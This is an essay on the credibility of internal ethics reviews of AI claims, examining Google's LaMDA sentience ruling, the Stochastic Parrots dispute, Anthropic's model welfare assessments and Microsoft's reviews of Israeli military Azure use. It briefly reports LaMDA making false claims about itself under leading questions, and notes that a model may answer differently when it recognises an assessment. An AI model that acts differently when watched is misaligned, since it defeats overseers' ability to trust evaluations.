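# Can a company's internal ethics review credibly settle disputed claims about its own AI systems?

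## What an ethics ruling is, and what makes one believable

In an internal ethics review, people whom an organisation employs, appoints or pays examine an ethical or safety question about that organisation. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) do this in several ways. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) described two standing committees: Microsoft's Aether, which advises the company's leadership on AI, and DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee, which oversees its human rights policy. Other companies rely on internal auditors, who check the company's controls and report to its board of directors, or hire a law firm when a problem arises.

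Most internal ethics review attracts no notice. It becomes contentious when an employee, a customer or a stranger makes a claim about one of the company's AI systems and the company, or part of it, disputes the claim. The first people to rule on the claim usually depend on the company for their pay. They may issue a clearance, which is a ruling that the claim is unsupported. Or they may rule against the company's interest, which can lose it money, damage its reputation or lead it to cancel a product. Outsiders then have to decide how far to believe the reviewers.

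### Advising, approving and adjudicating

Ethics bodies do three jobs, often under one name. Advising means helping someone think through a decision, and that person may ignore the advice. Approving means examining a plan before anyone carries it out, with the power to stop or change it. Adjudicating means deciding a dispute after the event.

Medicine has long had bodies of this sort. In the US, an institutional review board (IRB) must approve research on human subjects. Many other countries call such a board a research ethics committee. A hospital ethics committee is the hospital's own group of doctors, nurses, lawyers, chaplains and others that advises on disputes about a patient's treatment and in some places decides them.

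In *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication*, the legal philosopher Lon Fuller (1978) argued that the distinguishing feature of adjudication is an institutional guarantee that the disputants can present proofs and reasoned arguments. Its other familiar features follow from that guarantee. There must be a judge to hear the arguments. The judge must be impartial and the decision must answer the arguments, because otherwise presenting them would be pointless. A judge at a livestock show may be impartial but does not adjudicate, because the show does not guarantee the owners of the cattle a chance to argue.

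Advisers and approvers can do excellent work without any of this. An adviser can properly hear only the side that asked for help. An approver mostly predicts from documents the applicant supplies, and both usually want a sound project. An adjudicator has to reconstruct a past event from conflicting accounts, and may have to rule against an employer or against an earlier decision by the same body. A board that approved a model's release in March, for example, is badly placed to judge a complaint in June that the model should not have been released.

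AI review boards mostly act as gatekeepers. Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024) interviewed 17 practitioners in 2023 for *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, and eight said their organisation had such a board. The boards mostly reviewed algorithms during development or before release, and three of the eight had no power to decide anything. Interviewees named no measure of success, or had not yet settled on one, for four of the eight boards. One board in the health sector counted approvals and problems caught before deployment, and one in finance measured success by a lack of public failures. These measures are sensible for a gatekeeper, but a lack of public failures would be a perverse measure for a board that rules on disputed claims, because every complaint it upheld in public would count against it.

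Hospital ethics committees show that a committee can move from advising to deciding without being redesigned. In 1983 a US presidential commission on medical ethics wanted the committees to offer only non-binding recommendations, according to *The Notion of Neutrality in Clinical Ethics Consultation*. Yet Wolf (1991), in *Ethics Committees and Due Process*, pointed out that in the commission's own survey more than 30% of committees already counted making treatment decisions among their functions. Wolf distinguished an informal Consultation Model, which serves the medical staff and gives the patient no procedural protection, from a formal Adjudicatory Model, which centres on the patient's rights. Committees switched between the two, so a patient's family could find that what had looked like a colleague's advice to the doctor had in practice settled the dispute. More than twenty years later,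 Pope (2014), in *The Growing Power of Healthcare Ethics Committees Heightens Due Process Concerns*, described the same mismatch in committees that had moved from mediation to adjudication but kept their old form.

Even advising and approving work badly when one committee does both. In Italy, a 2013 decree gave the committees that approve drug trials the added task of advising on ethical questions in patient care. Four years later, the national bioethics committee recognised that the committees were not giving this advice (Refolo, Raimondi and colleagues, 2025, *The New Organization of Ethics Committees in Italy*).

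### Four kinds of contested claim

How much a ruling can achieve also depends on what the claim is about, because different claims need different evidence.

Some claims are about what a system did, for example that an AI agent deleted a customer's database. Logs, incident records and a rerun of the same inputs on the same version of the model can usually settle these claims, if the company kept the records, the inputs and that version of the model.

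Other claims concern whether the company followed its own rules, for instance whether it finished the tests its safety policy required before releasing a model. Reviewers need the policy in force at the time, the dated test results, the record of who signed off, and interviews with those people. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, rate this kind of audit as the cheapest and least disruptive, but warn that it can fail to reflect the technical reality. Their example is Equifax, the credit-reporting company hacked in 2017, which had risk registers and incident policies on file but had left known vulnerabilities unpatched.

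People can agree on all the facts about a use and still dispute whether it is acceptable. Axon, the maker of the Taser, once announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools, and a person could know exactly what such a drone would do and still object to it. Evidence about likely harms and benefits narrows such a disagreement, and a clear law may settle it. The rest is a question of values, on which an ethicist on the company's payroll has no special authority. These disputes are also hard to rule on because they are what Fuller called "polycentric," meaning that each decision affects many others. In his example, a court finds a railway negligent for not building an underpass at one crossing. That crossing may be no different from the others on the line, and building underpasses at all of them might kill more people in blasting accidents than the crossings do. A ruling that one customer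 may not use an AI product in a certain way likewise affects other customers, who take no part in the review. Fuller thought that managers and negotiators handle heavily polycentric problems better than judges do. Reviewers can still rule on the narrower question of whether the use broke a standard that the company had already published.

Finally, someone may claim that a system has moral status, meaning that its welfare matters for its own sake. A Google engineer in effect did so in 2022 by calling the company's LaMDA chatbot sentient. No evidence now available could settle such a claim. Behavioural tests and studies of a model's internal workings can make it more or less probable, but theories of consciousness differ on which findings count, and a model trained on human writing can produce fluent reports of feelings whether or not it has any. Reviewers can establish whether the company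 investigated the question competently, but if they conclude that the system has no moral status, that conclusion is an opinion.

### Correct rulings and credible rulings

A ruling is correct if the facts are as the reviewers found them. It is credible if an outsider who knows how the reviewers reached it has good reason to change their mind. A ruling can easily be correct without being credible. If a committee always clears its employer, its rulings will all be correct in a year when every complaint is baseless, but they give outsiders no reason to change their minds, because the committee would have cleared the company anyway. Internal audits of AI have this problem in practice. According to *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025), companies find them useful for improving products, but the public and other outsiders do not regard them as credible or independent.

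An invented example shows how large the gap can be. An outsider gives a claim a 30% chance of being true. A company body upholds 40% of the true claims that come before it and 1% of the false ones. An independent body upholds 85% of true claims and 5% of false ones. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the chance that the claim is true once a ruling is in:

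P(true | ruling) = P(true) × P(ruling | true) ÷ [P(true) × P(ruling | true) + P(false) × P(ruling | false)]

For a clearance by the company body that is (0.30 × 0.60) ÷ (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.99), or about 21%. The other cases are easier to follow as counts. Out of 1,000 such claims, 300 are true and 700 false, and the two bodies would sort them like this:

| Ruling | True claims | False claims | Chance that the claim is true |
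|---|---|---|---|
| Company body clears | 180 | 693 | 21% |
| Independent body clears | 45 | 665 | 6% |
| Company body upholds | 120 | 7 | 94% |
| Independent body upholds | 255 | 35 | 88% |

The company body's clearances are correct 79% of the time, but the outsider already put the chance that the claim was false at 70%, so a clearance barely changes a reasonable person's view. A ruling against the company changes it more than the same ruling from an independent body would, because the company body so rarely upholds a false claim.

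The arithmetic doesn't assume that anyone is dishonest. A body can miss 60% of true claims because it sees too few records, applies too narrow a standard, or reads ambiguous evidence the way its colleagues at the company do. A conflict of interest is a stake that could bias a reviewer's judgement, whether or not it does, and that possibility is enough to weaken a clearance. The 94% figure depends on the 1% figure, which assumes the company has a strong reason not to uphold false claims against itself. That reason disappears if a finding does the company little harm or conveniently blames somebody who has already left.

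### Seven questions about design

Outsiders cannot observe these rates. Measuring them would require a set of past claims whose truth had been established in some other way, and few companies could offer one. An outsider who thinks a clearance is equally likely to have come from a body like the first or one like the second is left with a probability of about 14%, compared with 6% if the body could prove it was like the second. A good body that cannot show it is good therefore reassures outsiders much less than it could. Outsiders can, however, inspect how the company set the body up.

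1. Who may bring a claim? In a survey from the early 1980s that Wolf cites, every hospital committee let the doctor in charge of the case start a review, and most did not let the patient do so. A body that hears only management's questions will seldom rule against management.
2. Who judges, and who pays them? Employees who sit on an internal board have little protection if they annoy their superiors, and management can disband the board, as Schuett and colleagues note. Direct funding also gives the company leverage over an outside board, so they prefer an indirect route, such as a trust that the company funds several years ahead.
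3. What evidence do the judges see? A company can withhold documents, delay them or bury the important one in a long file. Judges who can pull logs and interview staff themselves depend less on its goodwill.
4. What standard do they apply? An accusation, in an analysis that Fuller took from the logician Gottlob Frege, needs a principle by which to condemn the act as well as an accuser and an accused. Reviewers who choose the principle after seeing the facts can reach any result. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on AI system audits, found shortcomings in adherence to a fixed standard, and most of the audits also lacked an external, independent auditor.
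5. Do they publish their reasons? An outsider cannot test an argument that nobody has shown them. Where secrets are at stake, a summary or a redacted version is better than a bare verdict.
6. Does the ruling bind the company? Schuett and colleagues think it very difficult, if not impossible, to make an internal board's decisions legally binding. A contract can bind a company to an outside board's decisions, though the worst legal result of defying them is liability for breach.
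7. Is there an appeal, to a different body with the power to change the ruling? The appeal has to be usable. Families in hospital disputes can often go to court in theory, but Pope observes that many lack the money, and that judges tend to defer to the committee anyway.

The second and third questions probably matter most for a clearance. A body can publish its reasons, bind the company and allow an appeal, and still mislead people if its members saw only what management chose to send them.

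### The case for internal review

Independence is worth little without access to good records. Suppose the independent body in the example had poor records and upheld only 30% of true claims, while still upholding 5% of false ones. The outsider would then put the probability that a claim is true at 24% if the body rejected it and only 72% if the body upheld it. Both rulings would be less informative than the company body's.

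Insiders already have access that outsiders must negotiate for. Gomez and colleagues list the advantages of an in-house audit team at a frontier AI company, meaning one that builds the most capable general-purpose models. Its members know how the safety procedures work in daily practice, remember past failures, and can check whether anyone fixed them. Outside firms know less about the systems and the culture, so they find it harder to tell whether a control is in use or only documented. In-house staff can also examine sensitive material, such as a model's code or a method for defeating its safeguards, without moving it off the company's secure systems. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue for outside auditors in *Frontier AI Auditing* and think third parties are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework", but they accept that many safety details are legitimately confidential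 and need experts to interpret them.

Internal review can also be fast. Gomez and colleagues put a rapid review at six to eight weeks, in an industry where major models had been appearing about every 110 days. Speed is also much of the appeal of hospital committees because, as Pope notes, when a treatment dispute goes to court, the patient often dies before the full hearing. Privacy can protect both the person who complains and the company, but it also stops outsiders from checking the result.

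The UN's *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) try to keep these benefits without letting a company rule on complaints against itself. They call on companies to run or join complaint procedures, so that people can raise harms early and have them remedied directly. The commentary reprinted in Shift's *Pillar 3*, an online edition of the principles' chapter on remedies, mentions speed and lower cost among the advantages of such procedures. But a company cannot legitimately "both be the subject of complaints and unilaterally determine their outcome". Under the principles, a company's own procedure should seek agreement through dialogue, and if a decision is needed, an independent third party should make it.

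## Google's rulings on LaMDA and on a critical paper

In 2022 Google rejected an engineer's claim that its chatbot LaMDA was sentient, meaning that it had feelings or experiences. Most outside experts thought Google was right, but the company published almost nothing about how its reviewers had decided. Google's judgment was also less credible because in 2020 it had parted with a well-known AI ethicist in a dispute over a paper on the risks of language models.

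### The claim and the transcripts

The chatbot ran on LaMDA, short for Language Model for Dialogue Applications. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) describe in *LaMDA* how Google trained the model to predict the next fragment of text in 1.56 trillion words of dialogue and web pages. Paid raters then judged sample replies on several criteria, including whether they were likely to catch someone's attention or arouse their curiosity, and Google used the ratings to tune the model.

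Blake Lemoine, a software engineer in Google's Responsible AI organisation, began chatting with LaMDA in autumn 2021 to test it for discriminatory language and hate speech. Tiku (2022) reports in the Washington Post article *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life* that Lemoine pressed further after noticing the chatbot talking about its rights and personhood. In April 2022 he shared a memo with top executives.

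That memo, *Is LaMDA Sentient?* (Lemoine, 2022), presented an "interview" assembled from nine chats that Lemoine and an unnamed collaborator had held with LaMDA over two days in March. They shortened the chats, changed the order of some exchanges and reworded some of their own questions, marking those as edited. They said they had left LaMDA's wording alone, though they sometimes joined several replies into one. They also supplied the raw transcripts and told colleagues where to find the server logs, so Google's reviewers could check the editing. The introduction to the version Lemoine released in June mentions the merging and the edited questions but not the reordering.

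A worse problem was that Lemoine asked leading questions. Near the start of the conversation, he told LaMDA he assumed it would like more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked whether that was true. This was a very clear cue for a chatbot built to continue conversations plausibly, and LaMDA replied that it was a person.

Lemoine's memo was more cautious than the headlines that followed. He wrote that nobody could yet answer the question definitively, and he recalled the philosopher John Searle telling a Google audience that the field was "pre-theoretic". He asked Google to study the matter scientifically, a narrower request that its reviewers could have ruled on. Harrison Dupré reported in *Fired Engineer Says He Begged Google to Test Whether Experimental AI Was* that Lemoine later told the Guardian he had urged Google for weeks to run experiments and that it refused.

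### The two reviewers

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, and Jen Gennai, the head of Responsible Innovation, looked into the claim and dismissed it. Both had ties to LaMDA. Agüera y Arcas co-wrote the paper by Thoppilan and colleagues that introduced the system. Gennai did not, but according to Google's *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation*, she founded and led the team that applied the company's AI Principles, its ethical charter. That team ran Google's central ethics reviews, and LaMDA had been through several reviews under the same principles. A finding in Lemoine's favor would have raised awkward questions about whether Google could keep testing LaMDA, sell it or switch it off.

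Agüera y Arcas was not an obvious sceptic, however, so he probably did not dismiss Lemoine's memo out of reflex. In an Economist article published the same week as Tiku's, he argued that neural networks were making strides towards consciousness. ABC7 News' *No, Google's AI is not sentient* quotes him on his first months with LaMDA: "I increasingly felt like I was talking to something intelligent."

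Lemoine did not accept the ruling. He invited a lawyer to represent LaMDA and spoke to a representative of the House Judiciary Committee about what he considered unethical conduct at Google. On 6 June 2022 Google put him on paid leave for breaching its confidentiality policy. Just before he lost access to his account, he sent a message headed "LaMDA is sentient" to a 200-person mailing list, and nobody replied. The Washington Post published his story on 11 June. Google dismissed him on 22 July, as Kantrowitz (2022) first reported in *Google Fires Blake Lemoine, Engineer Who Called Its AI Sentient*.

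### What Google published

Google gave its ruling through a spokesman, Brian Gabriel, who said that a team including ethicists and technologists had reviewed Lemoine's concerns "per our AI Principles" and had told him there was no evidence that LaMDA was sentient "(and lots of evidence against it)". Google did not publish that evidence or say what it meant by sentience, what test the team had applied, who was on the team besides the two executives, or whether anyone had read the full logs.

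The AI Principles could not have supplied the test, because they contain no way of telling whether a system is sentient and no rule about what to do if it is. Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) lists the principles as seven aims, such as avoiding unfair bias and protecting privacy, and four kinds of application that Google will not pursue, such as weapons.

Gabriel offered one general explanation, that systems like LaMDA imitate the exchanges found in millions of sentences and "can riff on any fantastical topic". That is a good reason to discount LaMDA's descriptions of its feelings, but it is not evidence that LaMDA had none, because an unreliable report can still be true. Evidence against sentience would need a further argument, for instance that consciousness requires some feature LaMDA lacked, and Google did not make one in public.

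Engadget's *Google fires researcher who claimed LaMDA AI was sentient* reproduces Google's statement on dismissing Lemoine. In it, Google says that LaMDA had been through "11 distinct reviews" and, shortly afterwards, calls Lemoine's claims "wholly unfounded". A hurried reader might assume that eleven panels had considered whether LaMDA was sentient.

Google's AI Principles reviews could have approved LaMDA without anyone considering whether it was sentient. In its progress update, Google explains that reviewers give "launch guidance" by approving a project, approving it with recommendations or asking for a broader rework. They look mainly at how a product will affect people and its surroundings, so harm to the model itself fell outside their task. For LaMDA, Google named fairness, factual accuracy and anthropomorphization, the tendency to see human traits in objects. A reviewer who asks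 how to stop users from mistaking a chatbot for a person has already assumed that it isn't one, so reviewing for anthropomorphization didn't test Lemoine's claim. The accompanying tests measured the quality and safety of LaMDA's replies and how many of its factual statements had support from a source.

A later dispute suggests how much pressure Gennai's office was under even in its routine work of approving launches. In March 2023 two of her reviewers recommended blocking the release of Bard, a chatbot that Google first built on a version of LaMDA. According to Business Insider, people familiar with the process told the New York Times that Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the risks. Gennai replied that she had added to the reviewers' list of risks before passing the analysis up. In a statement reproduced by the AI Incident Database, she also said that the decision was not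 hers alone. Google released Bard soon afterwards, calling it an experiment.

### Why most experts agreed with Google

Kahn (2022) wrote in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher’s claim that his chatbot became ‘sentient’* that AI researchers broadly agreed Lemoine was wrong. There was some dissent. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, had suggested that February that large neural networks might be "slightly conscious". But most specialists who commented sided with Google, and they did not need its confidential evidence to reach that view.

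They knew how such systems worked. *LaMDA* describes a chat that the developers opened with a single greeting in which the model introduced itself as Mount Everest. Raters judged 91% of its replies to be in character, and in one reply it said that Edmund Hillary was 33 "when he first reached the top of me". Talking in the first person is therefore not good evidence of being a person, since the model did it while playing a mountain.

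LaMDA's answers in the interview also included false statements, such as that it took pleasure in spending time with friends and family and that it meditated every day. Another answer was that its code contained variables for tracking its emotions. Lemoine replied that the code was mostly a huge neural network in which nobody knew how to find such things. LaMDA's design was also ordinary. *Deanthropomorphising NLP* (2022) points out that it used the same basic architecture as OpenAI's GPT-3 and that Google had trained it on informal conversation so that it would sound conversational.

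Tiku came closest to running a public test. She first asked LaMDA whether it thought of itself as a person, and it said no. Lemoine said LaMDA had told her what she wanted to hear, because she had never treated it like a person. She then followed his advice on phrasing, and the conversation went smoothly. His explanation may well be correct, but it casts as much doubt on his own transcripts as on LaMDA's first answer to Tiku.

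The most persuasive outside opinion came from Margaret Mitchell, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team until the company fired her in 2021. She admired Lemoine and used to introduce him to new colleagues as "Google's conscience". In remarks quoted by BigDATAwire (2022), he named her among the outsiders who had helped him gather his evidence. But when she read a shortened version of his memo, she saw a computer program, not a person. She had no reason to protect Google and some reason to side with Lemoine, so her view was more credible than the company's.

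Google's ruling was therefore probably right, but it did little to persuade anyone. Suppose an outsider had given Lemoine's claim a 1% chance of being true. A clearance from a panel like the hypothetical one in the previous section, which misses 60% of true claims, would lower that only to about 0.6%. Outsiders were confident the claim was false because they already knew about language models and could read the transcripts, which were available only because Lemoine had broken Google's rules.

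### Google's side

Google said it dismissed Lemoine for his conduct, not his beliefs. He had chosen to "persistently violate clear employment and data security policies", according to the company's statement in the Washington Examiner's *Google fires software engineer who claimed LaMDA AI chatbot is sentient*. His memo was marked privileged and confidential, and few employers would ignore an employee who published such a document and took complaints about an unreleased product to Congress.

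The claim was also unusually hard to review. No accepted test for sentience existed, as Lemoine conceded, so Google was not obviously negligent in declining to invent one at his request. He told Tiku that he had concluded, as a priest, that LaMDA was a person, and had then tried to run experiments to prove it. It is hard to imagine any ruling changing his mind. Google also said that hundreds of researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA and that the company knew of nobody else making such claims, according to Android Central's *Engineer claims Google's AI is sentient*.

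These points justify disciplining Lemoine more than they justify Google's silence about its review. Without revealing trade secrets, Google could have published a page or two explaining what its reviewers had read, whether they had repeated Lemoine's questions with the opposite slant, and why they saw no case for further study. Lemoine also could not appeal to an outside ethics council, because Google had announced one in 2019 and dissolved it within days.

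### The "Stochastic Parrots" paper

*LaMDA Comes Alive?* recounts that Lemoine, with the 2020 dispute in mind, linked his treatment to that of earlier Google ethicists. Timnit Gebru and Mitchell, who led the Ethical AI team together, had written *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with the linguist Emily Bender and others. They argued that large language models use a great deal of energy, absorb prejudices from more text than anyone can check, and produce fluent sentences that readers mistake for evidence of understanding. Tiku noted that the paper had warned about the sort of belief Lemoine had in LaMDA.

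In November 2020 a Google manager told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. Gebru asked who had objected and why, and said she would arrange to leave if Google didn't tell her. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately, but Gebru says that Google fired her.

Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, then gave staff two main objections. He said the authors had sent the paper for internal review a day before the conference deadline, when Google required two weeks, and had ignored recent work on making language models more efficient and less biased. The first objection concerns whether they followed company rules. The second is a normal criticism of an academic paper, but referees who make it usually ask for revisions. The conference's own reviewers accepted the paper, which came out in March 2021. Their decision showed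 that specialists outside Google thought the work fit to publish, though it did not prove the authors right.

Google also introduced a wider review of papers on "sensitive topics" in 2020, according to Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020). Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before starting work on certain subjects, and in at least three cases Google asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. The subjects included bias in Google's own services, according to Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), which carried the same story. A senior manager told one study's authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they need not hide from the real challenges. Google explained on an internal page, quoted by the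 reporters Dave and Dastin, that seemingly inoffensive projects increasingly raised "ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues".

A company may reasonably check papers for trade secrets or legal problems, but when public relations staff help review research on its own products, outsiders can't tell whether the company rejected a paper because it was weak or because it was embarrassing. In February 2021 Google promised new procedures for sensitive employee departures and a clearer review process, with a questionnaire to assess each project's risk, but it kept the decisions in-house. That month it fired Mitchell, saying she had broken its security rules by moving files out of the company.

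Employees who had watched Gebru and Mitchell leave might have kept unwelcome opinions about LaMDA to themselves, so the lack of support for Lemoine within Google is weaker evidence against his claims than Google implied. It is still some evidence, because outside experts had no such reason to keep quiet and mostly disagreed with him too.

### Moral-status claims since 2022

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has taken a more open approach. In spring 2025 it announced a programme on model welfare, and it included a welfare assessment in Claude Opus 4's system card, the document a company publishes about a new model's tests and risks. The card covered Anthropic's own studies of which tasks the model preferred and how it behaved in conversation with itself, along with an outside evaluation by Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that studies AI welfare. According to NYU (2025), which hosted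 a discussion between the two organisations, both stressed that nobody should take the evidence at face value.

Both organisations described what they had done and observed, without ruling on a complaint or declaring whether the model was sentient. That is about as much as anyone can credibly offer on the question of sentience. Eleos is independent of Anthropic in that its staff work elsewhere, but it needs the company's cooperation to study models before their release.

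The practice continued in 2026. That spring, Eleos assessed Claude Mythos Preview, mostly by interviewing it. *Eleos AI Research*, an online summary of the findings, reports that the model was much less suggestible about its welfare than Opus 4. A less suggestible model is less likely to agree with whatever the questioner assumes, which was the weakness in Lemoine's transcripts. Mythos Preview still spoke readily as though it had experiences, but it usually hedged. In July, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 viewed its circumstances as mildly positive, according to *Claude Opus 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the assessment.

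Even careful interviews with a model are weak evidence. Anthropic trains Claude to give certain kinds of answers, and *The AI welfare movement's uncertainty principle* asks whether questioning it afterwards is like a pastry chef asking a croissant if it is flaky. A company that wanted its review to find no feelings could train its model to deny having them. In *Opus 4.8 Part 2*, Mowshowitz adds that a model's answers depend heavily on the setting, so it may answer differently in an obvious welfare assessment than it does elsewhere. He could make that criticism because Anthropic had described its assessments, whereas nobody could examine Google's review of LaMDA in the same way.

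## Microsoft's reviews of the Israeli military's use of its cloud and AI

In May 2025 Microsoft announced that it had found no evidence that its technology had harmed people in Gaza, or that Israel's defence ministry had broken Microsoft's terms of service. Four months later it cut off some services to an Israeli military unit, because a second review had found evidence supporting parts of a newspaper report about mass surveillance. Good records could do much to settle these claims, unlike the claim that LaMDA was sentient.

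### The first review

Microsoft sells the Israeli military software, engineering help and access to Azure, a cloud platform on which customers rent storage, computing power and AI tools. In January 2025, the Guardian and two partners, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, reported on leaked documents about this business. According to +972 Magazine's *Leaked documents expose deep ties between Israeli army and Microsoft*, the army's monthly use of Azure's AI services in March 2024 was 64 times its level just before the Gaza war. An officer from Unit 8200, Israel's electronic intelligence agency, also said he had worked with Azure staff on a system for monitoring Palestinians, and that they had come to an army base to discuss running it on Azure.

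A month later, Mednick, Burke and Biesecker (2025) reported in *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* that the military used Azure to compile, transcribe and translate phone calls and texts gathered through mass surveillance, and could then check the results against its targeting systems. Their source was an Israeli intelligence officer who worked with those systems.

In response to these reports and to complaints from its employees, Microsoft conducted an internal review and hired an outside firm for additional fact-finding. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. On 15 May, Microsoft (2025) published the result in an unsigned blog post, saying it had found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used Azure or its AI to target or harm people in the conflict. A few paragraphs later, it omitted "to date" and made the broader claim that it had no evidence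 that the ministry had failed to comply with its terms of service or its AI code of conduct.

Microsoft admitted that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on clouds run by other companies. Biesecker, Burke and Mednick (2025) also noted in *Microsoft says it provided AI to Israeli military for war* that Microsoft did not name the outside firm, release its report or say whether the reviewers had spoken to the Israeli military.

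Microsoft did not say in its May statement that it does not open customers' files in investigations of this kind, so a reader could easily have concluded that the company knew what was happening on Azure itself.

### The Guardian's report and the second review

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian and its partners published a much more specific claim, that Unit 8200 was keeping recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls in a separate area of Azure. They based it on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, the documents suggested that Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data by July, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. The reporters could not tell how much of it belonged to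 Unit 8200. Three Israeli intelligence sources said the unit had used the archive to plan airstrikes in Gaza, and several sources said it had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

Microsoft, still relying on its May clearance, replied that it had never been aware of such surveillance, "including through the external review it commissioned". The Israeli military denied that Microsoft was helping it store or process data, or ever had. That denial is hard to reconcile with what Microsoft found in its own records a few weeks later.

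Nine days after the report, Microsoft said the Guardian had raised "additional and precise allegations" and announced a second review, by the law firm Covington & Burling with technical help from a consulting firm. Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, gave employees the interim result on 25 September in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025). The review had found evidence supporting "elements" of the Guardian's reporting, including information about the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services, so Microsoft had disabled certain subscriptions. Smith did not name the unit affected, but The Times of Israel's *IDF blocked from some Microsoft services* cites the Guardian's account that Microsoft told Israeli officials Unit 8200 had broken the company's terms.

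The move may have had little practical effect. An Israeli security official said it would do "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the military, according to Associated Press' *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products* (2025). Microsoft would not say how it would prevent the work from being shifted to the military's hundreds of other Azure subscriptions.

The decision still went against Microsoft's commercial interest, which makes it more believable than the clearance. In 2023 the company had expected the Unit 8200 partnership to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years. But by September, a second clearance would also have hurt the company. Sixty investors had demanded in July that Microsoft review how it oversees customers who misuse AI, and reporters already had some of its internal documents.

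### Why the first review missed it

Microsoft learned from the Guardian's report which unit to look at, what kind of data the unit was storing and where. Most of the evidence that then supported the report already existed. Smith said the second review had examined Microsoft's own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. Microsoft must already have had many of these in May, since it needs to know how much storage customers use to bill them.

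Neither review opened the ministry's files, so customer privacy does not explain the difference between them. Smith thanked the Guardian for drawing on outside sources with information that Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments". That is fair for the contents of the recordings, but Microsoft could have checked the storage figures without opening any files.

The first review cleared the ministry of breaking Microsoft's standard terms, so it should have examined the claim of mass surveillance on Azure. The Associated Press had reported such surveillance three months before the clearance, and Microsoft later said that those terms prohibited it. The review may have been too narrow. Its main finding was about targeting and harm, and someone looking for proof that Azure had helped to kill people might overlook a very large storage account.

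The reviewers also relied on interviews, and some of the people who knew most about the work were in Israel. An Israeli intelligence source told +972 Magazine that executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary could have guessed what Unit 8200 was storing, because the unit had told them it was running out of space for audio files. In May 2026 Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported that investigators from head office had summoned the subsidiary's general manager, Alon Haimovich, over a claim that local managers had not been fully open about the ministry's use of Microsoft's systems. Haimovich and several managers in the subsidiary's governance department left the company. Microsoft announced only that Haimovich was "stepping down" and praised the subsidiary's growth, according to The National (2026).

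*Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026), a commentary from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, argues that the first review cleared Microsoft partly because "those who knew most told the least". That may be right, but Microsoft has published no such finding. Any silence could also have a less damning explanation, since employees with Israeli security clearances may not have been free to tell head office what they knew.

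Even if local staff misled the reviewers, that would not show bad faith by the reviewers or head office. Showing bad faith would require evidence that they knew about the surveillance or deliberately avoided the records that would have revealed it. The most awkward fact for head office is that Satya Nadella, the chief executive, met Unit 8200's commander in 2021 and, according to the leaked documents, called the partnership "critical". But those documents do not seem to state the project's ultimate purpose explicitly, and Microsoft says that Nadella attended for ten minutes. On the public evidence, a narrow search and too much trust in interviews are enough to explain the mistake.

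### What "no evidence" was worth

The more likely a review was to detect any misuse that occurred, the more strongly a finding of no evidence suggests that there was none. Suppose an outsider initially puts the probability of misuse at 50% and assumes the reviewers never raise a false alarm. If the reviewers would detect real misuse 90% of the time, a finding of no evidence lowers that probability to about 9%. If they would detect it only 20% of the time, the probability falls only to about 44%.

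In May, Microsoft gave outsiders almost no way to tell which kind of search it had done on Azure. Without exposing a customer's data, it could have said whether the reviewers had compared storage use across military units or questioned the engineers who worked with Unit 8200.

The second review has the same limitation on a more serious question. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* (2026) points out that because nobody opened the files, the review left open what the military had stored and how it had used the data. Covington could not have established from business records alone whether the recordings helped to select targets for airstrikes. The September decision therefore superseded Microsoft's earlier clearance of the military under its terms of service, but it neither confirmed nor refuted the claim that Azure had contributed to deaths.

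Microsoft's privacy rule is reasonable, because hospitals, newspapers and other governments also keep confidential files on Azure, and few would stay if Microsoft searched customers' data whenever a reporter made an accusation. But a company that cannot look at its customers' data should say that it does not know what the data contains. Microsoft said in May that it did not know what was on other companies' clouds, and it should have said the same about the contents of its own.

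### A law firm as reviewer

Law firms suit this work because they know how to question witnesses and search large numbers of documents, and because a prominent firm risks its reputation if it misses something embarrassing. Microsoft says it chose Covington for its experience in independent investigations and in advising on business and human rights.

As the firm's client, however, the company still chooses the lawyers, pays them and decides what to publish. It can also limit what they see, as Duke University did with the outside reviewers of a disputed cancer-prediction model. In the US, a company can often claim legal privilege over an investigation directed by lawyers, which helps it keep the full report confidential.

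Microsoft published its final account, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, in early June 2026. Despite the title, the text calls Covington's work a "second attorney-directed internal investigation". "Internal" is the better word because Microsoft hired the firm. Microsoft also disclosed that the unnamed firm in the first review was a law firm, so both reviews used outside lawyers. Only the second, which started with a detailed newspaper report, found anything.

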